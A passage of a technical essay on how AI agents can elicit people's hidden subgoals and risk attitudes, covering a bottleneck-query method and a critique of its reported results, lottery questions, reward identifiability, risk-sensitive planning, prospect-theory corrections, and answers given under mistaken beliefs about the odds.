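Determinization doesn't change which states are bottlenecks, because it preserves the routes to the goal. Any route that could happen by chance in the original model is one the traveler can choose in the determinized model, and vice versa. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses a similar correspondence to extend landmarks, conditions that must hold at some point on the way to a goal, to planning with chance outcomes.

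To test whether a state s is a bottleneck, the agent solves a small planning problem with a reward for reaching the goal and a larger penalty for visiting s. If the best plan has a positive value, some route avoids s, so s isn't a bottleneck. The agent repeats this for every state in every determinized model and puts all the bottlenecks it finds on one list of candidates.

The agent needs to know quite a lot about what the human might believe. Tulli and colleagues call it a weak assumption that the agent has a set of possible human models, since the set could contain every model. But then every state would be a candidate, because for any state there is a model in which the only road to the museum runs through it. There would also be too many models to manage. With 16 states, there are up to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, ways to decide which states can lead directly to which. The reported tests used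 at most 20 human models at a time.

### Which candidates fit into one trip?

The agent now checks in its own model which candidates it can visit on the way to the goal. It starts with the whole list. If some policy visits every candidate, the agent follows that policy and asks nothing. Otherwise it drops candidates one at a time, in every possible order, until it reaches sets that it can visit in full. It keeps those to which it can't add another candidate without making the set impossible to visit in full.

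Suppose the candidates are the bridge, the center and an old market. Roadworks have closed the bridge, and the agent can pass through the center or the market, but not both. The largest achievable sets are then {center} and {market}, and the agent has to ask questions to find out whether either is enough.

### Planning the questions

Let B be the candidates the agent hasn't asked about, and K the ones the user has confirmed. The expected cost of asking about s next is

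Q(B, K, s) = C(s) + P(s is wanted) × V(B without s, K with s) + P(s is not wanted) × V(B without s, K)

where C(s) is the cost of the question itself and V is the expected cost of the questions still to come. V is 0 if the agent can stop, either because it can't achieve K or because it can achieve everything in K and B together. Otherwise V is the lowest Q of any candidate in B. The stopping rule is the same as in the deterministic algorithm, but the agent now plans the whole conversation instead of ranking questions one at a time.

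A recursion of this form describes an MDP. In the *query MDP*, a state records which candidates the user has said yes and no to, an action is a question, and the answer is random. Solving this MDP gives the agent a policy for asking questions.

If each question costs 1 and each answer is equally likely, the museum example works out as follows.

| First question | If yes | If no | Expected questions |
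|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Stop, the agent can't do it | 1.5 more on average | 1.75 |
| Center | 1.5 more on average | 1 more | 2.25 |

Each candidate can be confirmed, rejected or still open, so a query MDP for n candidates has 3ⁿ states and soon becomes too large to solve as n grows. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always optimal to ask first about the candidates that the agent can't achieve under any policy, such as the bridge. The agent can ask about these in any order, then solve a smaller query MDP for the rest. If 5 of 12 candidates are unachievable, the number of states falls from 531,441 to 2,187.

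Tulli and colleagues argue for the theorem by comparing what can happen after each kind of question. If the agent asks about the bridge, a yes ends the conversation, so at most one answer leads to more questions. If it asks about the center, there is at least one answer after which it still needs to know about the bridge. They add that the agent will eventually have to ask about the bridge anyway.

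That last step isn't quite right. If the tourist says yes to both the center and the market, the agent knows it can't satisfy the tourist and never has to ask about the bridge. The theorem still holds if all questions carry the same penalty and every answer is equally likely, as induction on the number of candidates shows. In their preprint, Tulli and colleagues make both answers equally likely in the query MDP, but they leave this condition out of the published version.

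Without it, the theorem can fail. Suppose the tourist wants the bridge with probability 0.1 and the center and the market with probability 0.9 each. Asking about the bridge first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the center first takes 2.09, because the agent will probably hear yes for both the center and the market and can then stop.

The order of questions about the unachievable candidates matters too. Finding out whether the user wants at least one of them is a standard case of the sequential testing problem, in which one checks facts one by one until they settle a question. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) gives the optimal rule for independent facts, which is to run the tests in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of a yes. With two unachievable candidates that the user wants with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, asking about the likelier one first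 takes 1.2 questions on average, while asking about the other first takes 1.9.

Equal likelihood seems a poor guess for most bottlenecks. For example, the tourist's route to the museum may also pass a particular traffic light, which hardly anyone would want to see.

The agent could also ask fewer questions by using each answer to narrow down the human's possible models. Suppose the tourist believes either that only the north bridge is open or that only the south bridge is. In fact both are open, but the agent can't fit both into one trip. If the tourist says they want to cross the north bridge, it must be a bottleneck in their model, so the south bridge isn't one and the agent can stop. But the query MDP doesn't keep track of which human models are still possible, so the agent asks about the south bridge as well. Tulli and colleagues claim that their strategy needs the minimal number of questions,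 but this is true only if earlier answers give no information about later ones.

### One chance in a million

Expected query cost is an average over the human's possible answers, weighted by the probability of each. It doesn't include the probabilities of action outcomes, because the agent removes those when it determinizes the human's model.

Suppose the tourist expects to take a bus through the center but knows that one time in a million the driver uses the ring road. Because the ring road avoids the center, the center isn't a bottleneck and the agent never asks about it. The tourist still thinks of going through the center as inevitable and sees no reason to mention it, which is the kind of omission the method is supposed to catch.

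The center also stops being a bottleneck if the tourist knows of a route that nobody would choose, such as a 40-kilometer walk around the city. Expectation Alignment would still make the center a candidate in both cases, because every policy that is optimal in the human's model takes the bus.

The same weakness made FF-Replan rely on unlikely outcomes. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, propose sorting an action's outcomes into primary outcomes and exceptions, and planning for at most k exceptions. If the ring road is an exception and k is 0, the center becomes a bottleneck again. They pick the primary outcomes by testing which choice works well on small problems. To find hidden subgoals, the agent would instead have to pick the outcomes the user has in mind.

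A state s could instead count as a bottleneck if no policy has more than a small probability δ, say 0.001, of reaching the goal without visiting s. To check this, the agent would turn s into a dead end and compute the highest probability of still reaching the goal. The published definition is the case δ = 0. A small positive δ would deal with the ring road, but not with the 40-kilometer walk, which always reaches the goal. The check would also depend on the probabilities in the human's model, so the agent could no longer reduce infinitely many possible models to a finite number.

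The agent also ignores probabilities when it decides what it can achieve, because a policy is defined as achieving its subgoals if no run reaches the goal without them. Suppose a bus takes the tourist through the center to the museum 90% of the time and straight to the museum otherwise. A boat goes through the center to the museum half the time and otherwise breaks down for good. By this definition, the boat achieves the subgoal of visiting the center and the bus doesn't, even though the bus always reaches the museum and is much more likely to take the tourist through the center.

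The published test for achievability would also fail to find the boat. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward for visiting everything and reaching the goal, and checks only whether that policy, here the bus, meets the definition. In the preprint, Tulli and colleagues also penalize runs that reach the goal without visiting the subgoals, and a large enough penalty would make the agent find the boat.

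### Simulations on small grids

Tulli and colleagues tested their method on four kinds of grid: a maze with random obstacles, four rooms joined by doors, a grid with puddles to avoid, and one with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared the method with a baseline that asks about every bottleneck. These are the average numbers of questions for 20 human models, with obstacles in 10% of the cells.

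| Domain | States | Planned questions | Asking about all | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 16 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 22.0% |
| Maze | 36 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 35.6% |
| Maze | 64 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 71.9% |
| Four Rooms | 16 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.0% |
| Four Rooms | 36 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 13.3% |
| Four Rooms | 64 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0% |
| Puddle | 16 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 26.7% |
| Puddle | 36 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 40.7% |
| Rocks | 16 (printed as 36) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 41.1% |
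| Rocks | 36 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 33.7% |

With 64 states, Puddle and Rocks gave about the same results as the maze. The method saved a lot in the best case but nothing in the largest Four Rooms grids.

The row for small Four Rooms grids is inconsistent. A drop from 3.7 questions to 2.0 is a 46% reduction, but the table lists 0.0% with no variation, which would mean that no run saved a question. The text gives a range of 22–41% for the smallest grids, which leaves this row out, yet it also highlights Four Rooms as an especially strong result, with p < 0.001. That p-value appears on a chart of running times, so it may not concern the number of questions.

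The largest grids present a more serious puzzle. Tulli and colleagues report an average of 5.8 human bottlenecks in the maze and 1.6 in Four Rooms, but the baseline, which is supposed to ask about every bottleneck, asked exactly twice as many questions, 11.6 and 3.2. The reported counts may be averages per human model, while the baseline asks about the bottlenecks of all the models combined, but then the exact factor of two would be a coincidence. If 5.8 and 1.6 are instead the numbers of different states to ask about, the saving in the maze falls from 72% to 45%, and in Four Rooms the method asked twice as many questions as necessary.

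The computation was also slow for such small problems. Pruning took 308 seconds in the 64-state maze and 325 seconds in Four Rooms. Its reported speedup was 1.05 times in the maze and 1.00 in Four Rooms, so the theorem brought almost no practical benefit at this size. Increasing the share of cells filled by obstacles from 10% to 15% raised the time needed to find the maze's bottlenecks from less than 2 seconds to 27.4 seconds.

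### Do people prefer fewer questions?

Unlike the earlier work on goal alignment, the published paper includes a study with people. Tulli and colleagues recruited 54 participants online and assigned each to one of two scenarios. In the tour scenario, participants wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, because they thought they needed a ferry. In the office scenario, they wanted coffee and expected the robot to use the dark roast beans on the shelf, because they believed it couldn't reach the light roast in the fridge or pantry.

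Every participant saw two robots. One asked about every possible location or action, for a total of 22 questions in the tour scenario and five in the office. The other asked one question, about a bottleneck the algorithm had picked out. Participants then watched a video of each robot doing the task and chose which one they would buy.

| Scenario | Participants | Chose the robot with one question | p-value |
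|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 28 | 20 (71.4%) | 0.03 |
| Office | 26 | 17 (65.4%) | 0.16 |
| Both | 54 | 37 (68.5%) | 0.009 |

The difference between the scenarios isn't statistically significant, so the study can't show whether people's preference grows with the number of questions they are spared.

The comparison does suggest that most people would rather answer one question than many. But it provides little evidence of how well either robot would find out what people want. The participants' goals came from the scenario, and their choice of robot measures how much they liked it, not how often it would satisfy users whose goals it didn't know. Participants also didn't have to choose between fewer questions and a better chance of success. Almost a third preferred the robot that asked about everything, even though its questions were far more tedious. In the preprint, Tulli and colleagues suggest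 testing whether people would accept more questions if this made the agent much more efficient.

### When the answers are wrong

The query MDP treats every answer as correct and final. Tulli and colleagues consider this reasonable for a first attempt and expect people to recognize an implicit subgoal in most simple situations.

Their study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants' responses matched the best way to do the task only 68.1% of the time, and at least 96.4% of participants got the questions about loading the coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take such errors as a sign that people's models differ from the robot's, which is the situation their method is designed for. But a response that doesn't match the best way to do a task can still be true of what the person wants, so 68.1% isn't necessarily the accuracy of people's answers about their goals.

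Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the study's design. Participants made an average of 2.37 mistakes on navigation questions and 1.71 on office questions. If each person saw only one scenario, the overall average should lie between these numbers, but it is 4.08, their sum. The reported percentages of participants who made at most two mistakes (18.6%) and exactly four (42.4%) match 11 and 25 people out of 59, but no whole numbers out of 54.

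If each answer did have a 68.1% chance of being right, independently of the others, three answers would all be right about 32% of the time and twelve about 1% of the time. This is a good reason to ask fewer questions. But the agent never checks an answer, so a single mistake can decide the outcome. A mistaken no makes it drop something the user wants. A mistaken yes to a place it can easily visit usually causes only a detour, but a mistaken yes to an unachievable candidate makes it report that it can't satisfy the user. The pruning theorem puts questions about unachievable candidates first.

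The wording of the question could produce mistakes of this kind. In an illustration of the method, the robot says it can't reach a subgoal and asks, "is this necessary?" Someone who thinks the ferry is the only way to the museum may well say the port is necessary, meaning that they have to go there to catch the ferry. The robot would take this to mean that they want to see the port. People who regard a state as inevitable are the most likely to misunderstand the question, and the method assumes that all users regard their hidden subgoals as inevitable.

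Even a respondent with a complete list of the goals can give misleading answers. Sikes and Sreedharan gave such a list to the language model that played the human in their tests. It sometimes replied that there were no goals beyond the ones listed, even though the agent asking the question couldn't see the list. They didn't measure how often this happened.

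## What kind of question shows how much risk the human accepts?

When a user says yes to a state or a fluent, the agent still doesn't know how much risk they would accept to get it. The agent can learn this by asking a lottery question, which decision analysts also call a standard gamble. The user chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble with stated odds. In the tea example, the robot might ask, "Would you rather have plain tea for certain, or an 80% chance of good tea and a 20% chance of no tea?"

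The table compares the answers of a user who finds plain tea nearly undrinkable (u = 0.1) with those of one who mainly wants a hot drink (u = 0.95).

| Question | User with u = 0.1 | User with u = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want good leaves? | Yes | Yes |
| Good tea or plain tea? | Good tea | Good tea |
| Plain tea or no tea? | Plain tea | Plain tea |
| Plain tea for certain, or an 80% chance of good tea? | The gamble | Plain tea |

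Only the lottery question tells these users apart, and the answer also tells the robot which shelf to go to.

### What an indifference point measures

To find u itself, the robot can vary the odds until the user finds the gamble and the plain tea equally good. If that happens when the probability of good tea is p, then

u = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A user who is indifferent at 0.7 therefore has u = 0.7. If each choice halves the range of possible values, seven choices narrow it to less than 0.01. A robot that only has to choose between these two shelves needs the user to make just one choice, because its decision depends only on whether u is above 0.8.

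Ranking the sure outcomes gives much less information. If a human prefers good tea to plain tea and plain tea to no tea, any three decreasing numbers fit that ranking.

Lottery questions leave only the zero and the unit of the scale open. Suppose two utility functions, u and v, both fit all of a user's answers, and let p be the probability at which the user is indifferent between an outcome x and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Then

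v(x) = v(worst) + p × (v(best) − v(worst))

and the same equation holds for u with the same p. So v is just u with a different zero and a different unit. For the 16 combinations of four fluents, the 14 unknown numbers require 14 indifference points.

### Comparing whole runs

In an MDP, the robot might learn rewards for individual steps rather than utilities for final outcomes. It could then show the user two trajectories, complete records of what happens in a run, and ask which is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what the robot still can't determine about the rewards from such answers, even with unlimited questions.

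Some of the ambiguity they leave is harmless. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the user's only reward is for good tea. We add a reward of 0.9 for picking up the tin and subtract 1 on the next step, when the robot puts the leaves in the pot. Discounting reduces the later change to 0.9, so the two cancel and every complete run has the same total reward as before. Questions about complete runs therefore can't reveal the change.

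This is an example of potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these changes add up to −Φ(start). If Φ is the same for every start state, all totals shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. But an agent shouldn't treat each learned reward as something the user cares about. In this example, the user doesn't value the robot picking up a tin for its own sake.

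The table gives some of their results. All four kinds of data also leave open the rewards for transitions that can never happen.

| What the agent learns from | What else stays open |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An error-free ranking of complete trajectories | Shaping, the unit, and possibly more, depending on the MDP |
| Comparisons with random errors of a known form | Shaping |
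| A ranking of lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping and the unit |

Answers with errors can reveal more than answers without them if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Skalse and colleagues assume this in a noisy-rational model like the one in Expectation Alignment. The odds of choosing the better option are exp(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in value. With β = 4, a user with u = 0.75 would choose plain tea over no tea about 95% of the time and good tea over plain tea about 73% of the time. The logarithms of these odds are 3 and 1, so plain tea lies three quarters of the way from no tea to good tea.

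It would be unwise to build a robot that relies on this result. Skalse and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. In practice, a person who has said they prefer good tea will probably give the same answer if asked another ninety-nine times.

The robot could also measure u without mentioning chance by asking about longer trajectories. For example, it could ask whether the user would rather have plain tea on five mornings, or good tea on four and nothing on the fifth. If rewards add up across mornings with no discount, the choice is between 5u and 4, so the answer again shows whether u is above 0.8. But someone might put up with one missed cup a week and still refuse a 20% risk of having no tea for a guest. Treating the two questions as equivalent assumes that the user is neutral to risk.

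### Comparing policies

When outcomes are uncertain, each policy is a lottery over trajectories, so a robot that asks "Should I use the top shelf or the bottom one?" is already asking the human to choose between lotteries. The robot's abilities determine the odds, which limits what it can learn from the answer.

Suppose the user values good tea at 1, plain tea at 0.6, and a broken pot with no tea at 0. A second user values them at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If the top shelf works 80% of the time, it is worth 0.8 to the first user and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the second, so they would give the same answer to every question about what this robot should do. If the gripper wears out and the top shelf works only half the time, it is worth 0.5 to the first user and 0.65 to the second. Plain tea is still worth 0.6 to both, so the robot should now get plain tea for the first user and try the top shelf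 for the second.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. They prove that if such changes can't be detected from the data, the learned rewards could imply any expected reward wherever the odds differ in a new environment. The theorem requires rewards that depend on which outcome occurs, as they do here. They leave to future work the question of how much ambiguity about the rewards would remain given a complete ranking of policies.

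The robot can avoid this problem by asking about odds that reveal how much risk the human accepts, even if none of its policies would produce those odds. The question can also leave out the robot and begin, "Suppose you had a 50% chance of good tea."

### Why adding up rewards ignores risk

For the last row of the table, Skalse and colleagues assume that a user's utility for a run equals the sum of its rewards. An agent that maximizes the expected sum is then risk neutral with respect to the total, so it treats a guaranteed total of 10 and a coin flip between 0 and 20 as equally good.

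This problem arises when a run produces several rewards, but not in the original tea example, where each run has only one outcome and a lottery question has already measured its utility. Suppose a robot has to bring ten cups to a party and gets a reward of 1 for each cup that arrives. It can carry them one at a time, with a 10% chance of dropping each, or put all ten on a tray, with a 10% chance of dropping the tray. An average of nine cups arrives either way, but most hosts would worry more about the tray.

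One solution is to apply a utility function to the total. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, do this for a person with constant risk sensitivity. The agent maximizes the certain equivalent, the sure total that the person would find as good as the gamble. For a risk-averse person with exponential utility,

certain equivalent = −(1/a) × ln E[exp(−a × total)]

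where a larger a means more aversion to risk. For small a, this is roughly the average minus a/2 times the variance. With a = 0.1, carrying the cups separately is worth 8.95 cups and using the tray is worth 8.41. A single lottery question about totals is enough to find a, if the formula fits the user. For example, a host who would just as soon have eight cups for certain as take a chance on the tray has an a of about 0.15.

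Exponential utility is convenient for planning because the reward collected so far multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so without discounting, the agent doesn't need to remember that reward. With other utility functions it generally does, and *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that one can then solve the problem as an ordinary MDP with an extended state space.

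Discounting complicates even the exponential case because it shrinks later rewards. The agent therefore treats later gambles as smaller and takes them more readily. The best action in a given state may then change over time, which fits the finding in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies need not be stationary.

A bigger problem is that exponential utility can imply absurd caution about large stakes from slight caution about small ones. Under the formula, someone who turns down a coin flip to lose 10 or win 11 must also turn down one to lose 77 or win any amount, however large.

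### Averaging over the worst cases

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte et al., 2017) mentions this problem as a reason to use risk measures instead. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the cost over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 1, it is the ordinary average. With α = 0.2, the CVaR is 5 cups for the tray and about 2.4 for separate trips.

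CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it satisfies four conditions. If one plan costs no more than another whatever happens, it counts as no riskier. Adding a sure cost raises the risk by the same amount. Multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. Finally, the risk of two costs combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks. The rule about multiplying costs prevents the absurd result above, because under it a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't change when all the stakes grow in proportion.

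Every coherent risk measure equals the average loss under the worst probability distribution in some set. For the tray, CVaR with α = 0.2 gives the same result as raising the chance of a fall from 10% to 50%. So a cautious answer may mean that the user dislikes the bad outcome or gives its probability extra weight.

A single lottery question can't separate these explanations. Suppose a user is indifferent between plain tea and a 90% chance of good tea, with no tea otherwise. If they maximize expected utility, u is 0.9. If they average over the worst half of cases, u is 0.8, because in that half the gamble produces good tea four times in five. The robot could then ask them to choose between an 80% chance of plain tea and a 72% chance of good tea, again with no tea otherwise. A user who maximizes expected utility would be indifferent, while one who averages over the worst half would choose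 the plain tea.

Singh and colleagues, extending earlier work led by Majumdar, infer risk attitudes from behavior instead of asking questions. Ten people in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With a minute of data from each driver, the method could imitate driving styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted their driving better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was a real danger. The test was small and used only one task, but it shows that people given the same task can differ a lot in how much risk they take.

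The drivers didn't know how likely each of the other car's maneuvers was, and people tend to dislike not knowing the odds. Singh and colleagues describe Ellsberg's example of two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the known urn, and they still prefer it when the prize is for a black ball. No estimate of the second urn's contents is consistent with both preferences. If a robot asks about "some chance of breaking the pot", the answer may partly reflect this dislike of unknown odds, so the question should state the probability.

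### Do people's answers fit together?

People's answers to lottery questions often contradict each other, even when the questions give exact numbers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known example, a version of the Allais paradox in which people make two choices.

| Choice | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
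| 1 | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose gambles 1 and 4. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0 and $2,500,000 has a utility of 1. Choosing gamble 1 then means that the utility of $500,000 is more than 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91, while choosing gamble 4 means that it is less, so no utility function fits both choices.

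This pattern is usually called the certainty effect, because the prize loses much of its appeal once it is no longer certain. The robot can run into the same problem. "Plain tea for certain, or an 80% chance of good tea?" and "A 50% chance of plain tea, or a 40% chance of good tea?" both test whether u is above 0.8. A user who picks plain tea the first time and good tea the second gives the robot incompatible answers.

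*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) explains such choices by supposing that people replace probabilities with decision weights, which are generally lower than the probabilities unless the probabilities are small. With a formula and a typical parameter from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper, an 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.61 and a 1% chance gets about 0.055, while certainty keeps a weight of 1. A user with u = 0.7 would then pick plain tea over the 80% gamble, because 0.7 is more than 0.61. In the other question, the 40% chance of good tea is worth 0.37 and the 50% chance of plain tea is worth 0.42 × 0.7, or 0.29, so they would pick the good tea.

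Answers also depend on which part of the question the person fills in. In the probability-equivalence method, which the robot used above, the sure outcome stays fixed and the person adjusts the probability. In the certainty-equivalence method, the gamble stays fixed and the person adjusts the sure outcome. Suppose someone says a sure €50 is as good as a 60% chance of €100. If we then ask what sure amount is as good as that gamble, they should say €50.

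Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people linked pairs of questions like these, in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Decision weights alone can't explain the inconsistencies, because both questions use the same gamble with the same odds. Hershey and Schoemaker propose that when people have to supply the odds, they take the sure outcome as their starting point. They then see the gamble as a chance of losing something they already have, so they demand better odds.

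### How large are the inconsistencies?

Later, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) compared five methods in an experiment with 65 economics students. The students considered living for a given number of years with health problems such as moderate pain and some difficulty walking. In the probability question, the alternative was a gamble that led either to the same number of years in full health or to death.

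At least a week later, the students saw each gamble again, with the odds they had given, and chose a number of years in poor health that, if certain, would be as good as the gamble. In another session, they compared this gamble with a 35% chance of the years in poor health and death otherwise. These are the median results for the milder of two health states.

| Years in the original question | Utility from sure outcome against gamble | Years given when the odds were fixed | Utility from gamble against gamble |
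|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.58 | 17 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 27 | 0.49 |
| 38 | 0.72 | 42 | 0.49 |

If the students had maximized expected utility, the first and third columns would match, and so would the second and fourth. A gap between 0.72 and 0.49 is large enough to change many decisions. With a 60% chance of success, for instance, taking the risk would be the better choice under one number but not the other.

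The answers were more consistent when both options were gambles. McCord and de Neufville had proposed such comparisons in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) to avoid the certainty effect. The two methods that asked students to compare gambles gave utilities that didn't differ significantly when the analysis assumed that each extra year of life was worth the same. When Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped that assumption, the utilities from these two methods differed too.

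Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method uses the same odds in every gamble. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) describes it as robust to probability weighting. Suppose raising the payoff on heads from €100 to €150 exactly makes up for a fixed loss on tails, and raising it from €150 to €220 exactly makes up for the same loss. Then the two increases are worth the same to the person, whatever weight they give to heads. The method needs an outcome that varies by degrees, such as money or waiting time, so it doesn't suit the choice between two kinds of tea.

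### Correcting the answers

The robot could instead keep the simple lottery question and correct the answer for known biases. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose doing this with estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They argue that expected utility may be the right theory for making decisions even if it doesn't accurately describe how people answer questions.

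In the tea example, suppose the user takes the sure plain tea as their starting point. The gamble then offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u otherwise. The user is indifferent when

w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With Tversky and Kahneman's typical values, including λ = 2.25, the correction is large.

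| Probability at which the user is indifferent | u without correction | u with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between probability and certainty equivalence. It worked less well in the 2007 experiment, which allowed 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, ten for each combination of health state and duration. Under expected utility, 44 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the correction with Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced this to 33. In three of six cases it overcorrected, so that certainty equivalence gave the significantly higher utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues also fitted the parameters to each student's answers. Using the median parameters for everyone reduced the number of significant differences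 to 15, but a better fit is expected when the parameters are chosen to fit the same data.

People also differ widely from the typical values. In the 2007 experiment, the range of λ covering the middle half of the students was about 1.5 wide on average, while the medians were only about 1.5 to 2.1. A correction that works for the average student could therefore be badly wrong for the one person who wants tea.

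Several papers claim that loss aversion disappears when the stakes are small. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) reply that these papers define loss aversion in a way that can confuse it with other effects, including probability weighting. If loss aversion does disappear for small stakes, the correction is too strong for a household robot, even if it works well in medicine.

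### Which answer is the mistake?

A user who is indifferent at 0.9 would choose plain tea over an 80% chance of good tea, which is the choice the robot faces. But the corrected u is 0.65, so the robot goes to the top shelf. It overrules the user's own answer because of a theory about how people in general answer such questions.

Infante and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning, which they call preference purification. It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In an experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received one wanted $7.12 to give it back. Owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. Similarly, in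 the Allais case, expected utility theory rules out choosing gambles 1 and 4 together but doesn't determine which choice to change.

They argue that purification presupposes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without this assumption. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This may answer the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine the value of u. A user can make their answers coherent by moving to 0.65, staying at 0.9, or settling somewhere in between.

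Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their correction only when interactive sessions to correct biases aren't possible. A household robot can usually ask again. It could tell the user that they chose plain tea when it was certain but good tea when both were uncertain, explain why the answers conflict, and let them revise either one. Some users will keep both answers, perhaps because they value not having to worry about the pot. The robot can still follow their answer about the choice it currently faces, but it has no single value of u to use when the odds change.

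## How should an answer be read when the human has the wrong odds in mind?

A lottery question states the odds. If the robot asks "Shall I use the top shelf?" instead, the human has to estimate the odds, so the answer depends on how often they think the robot will drop the tin. The robot should interpret the answer using the odds the human believes, even if it knows they are wrong.

Let b be the chance of success that the human has in mind. By Bayes' rule,

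p(u, b | answer) ∝ p(u, b) × P(answer | u, b)

A human who reasons correctly from their own beliefs says yes whenever b is higher than u. Under the noisy-rational model, the odds of a yes are exp(β(b − u)). The true chance, 0.8, doesn't appear in this formula because the robot needs it only afterwards, to choose a shelf. In a larger MDP, a utility function replaces u and a set of transition probabilities replaces b.

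*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a similar formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs from their actions. The beliefs in that formula are about which state the world is in, and the paper then assumes that the person knows the state exactly. The tea example needs the opposite assumption, that the person may be wrong about what an action will do.

### What the answer is worth

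Suppose the robot considers every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. Plain tea is then worth 0.5 on average, so a robot that asks nothing uses the top shelf, for an expected utility of 0.8. The value of an answer is how much it raises this expected utility.

If the robot asks a lottery question that states the true 80%, users with u above 0.8 choose plain tea. Each of them gains u − 0.8, so the answer is worth

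∫[0.8, 1] (u − 0.8) du = 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02

Now suppose the robot asks "Shall I use the top shelf?" and the human thinks it succeeds 99% of the time. They say yes unless u exceeds 0.99, so the answer is worth only

∫[0.99, 1] (u − 0.8) du = 0.00995 − 0.008 = 0.00195

Users with u between 0.8 and 0.99 would be better off with plain tea, but they say yes because they think the top shelf is nearly safe.

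A human who believes the chance is 40% says no whenever u is above 0.4. If the robot obeys, the result is

∫[0.4, 1] (u − 0.8) du = 0.42 − 0.48 = −0.06

so it would have done better not to ask. A robot that knows about the mistaken belief can avoid this loss. It infers from the no that u is somewhere between 0.4 and 1, which makes plain tea worth 0.7 on average. That is still less than 0.8, so the robot uses the top shelf whatever the human says, and the question gains it nothing.

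In general, obeying the answer is worth 0.02 − (b − 0.8)²/2.

| Chance the human believes | Value if the robot obeys | Value if it reads the answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00195 | 0.00195 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 0 |

Reading the answer correctly prevents harm but can't recover the lost information. The robot's decision depends on whether u is above 0.8, but the answer only shows whether u is above b.

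Small mistakes about the odds matter little here because they change few users' answers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where some of the simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the inferred rewards was small when people behaved much as the robot's model predicted, and it grew as their behavior moved further from the prediction.

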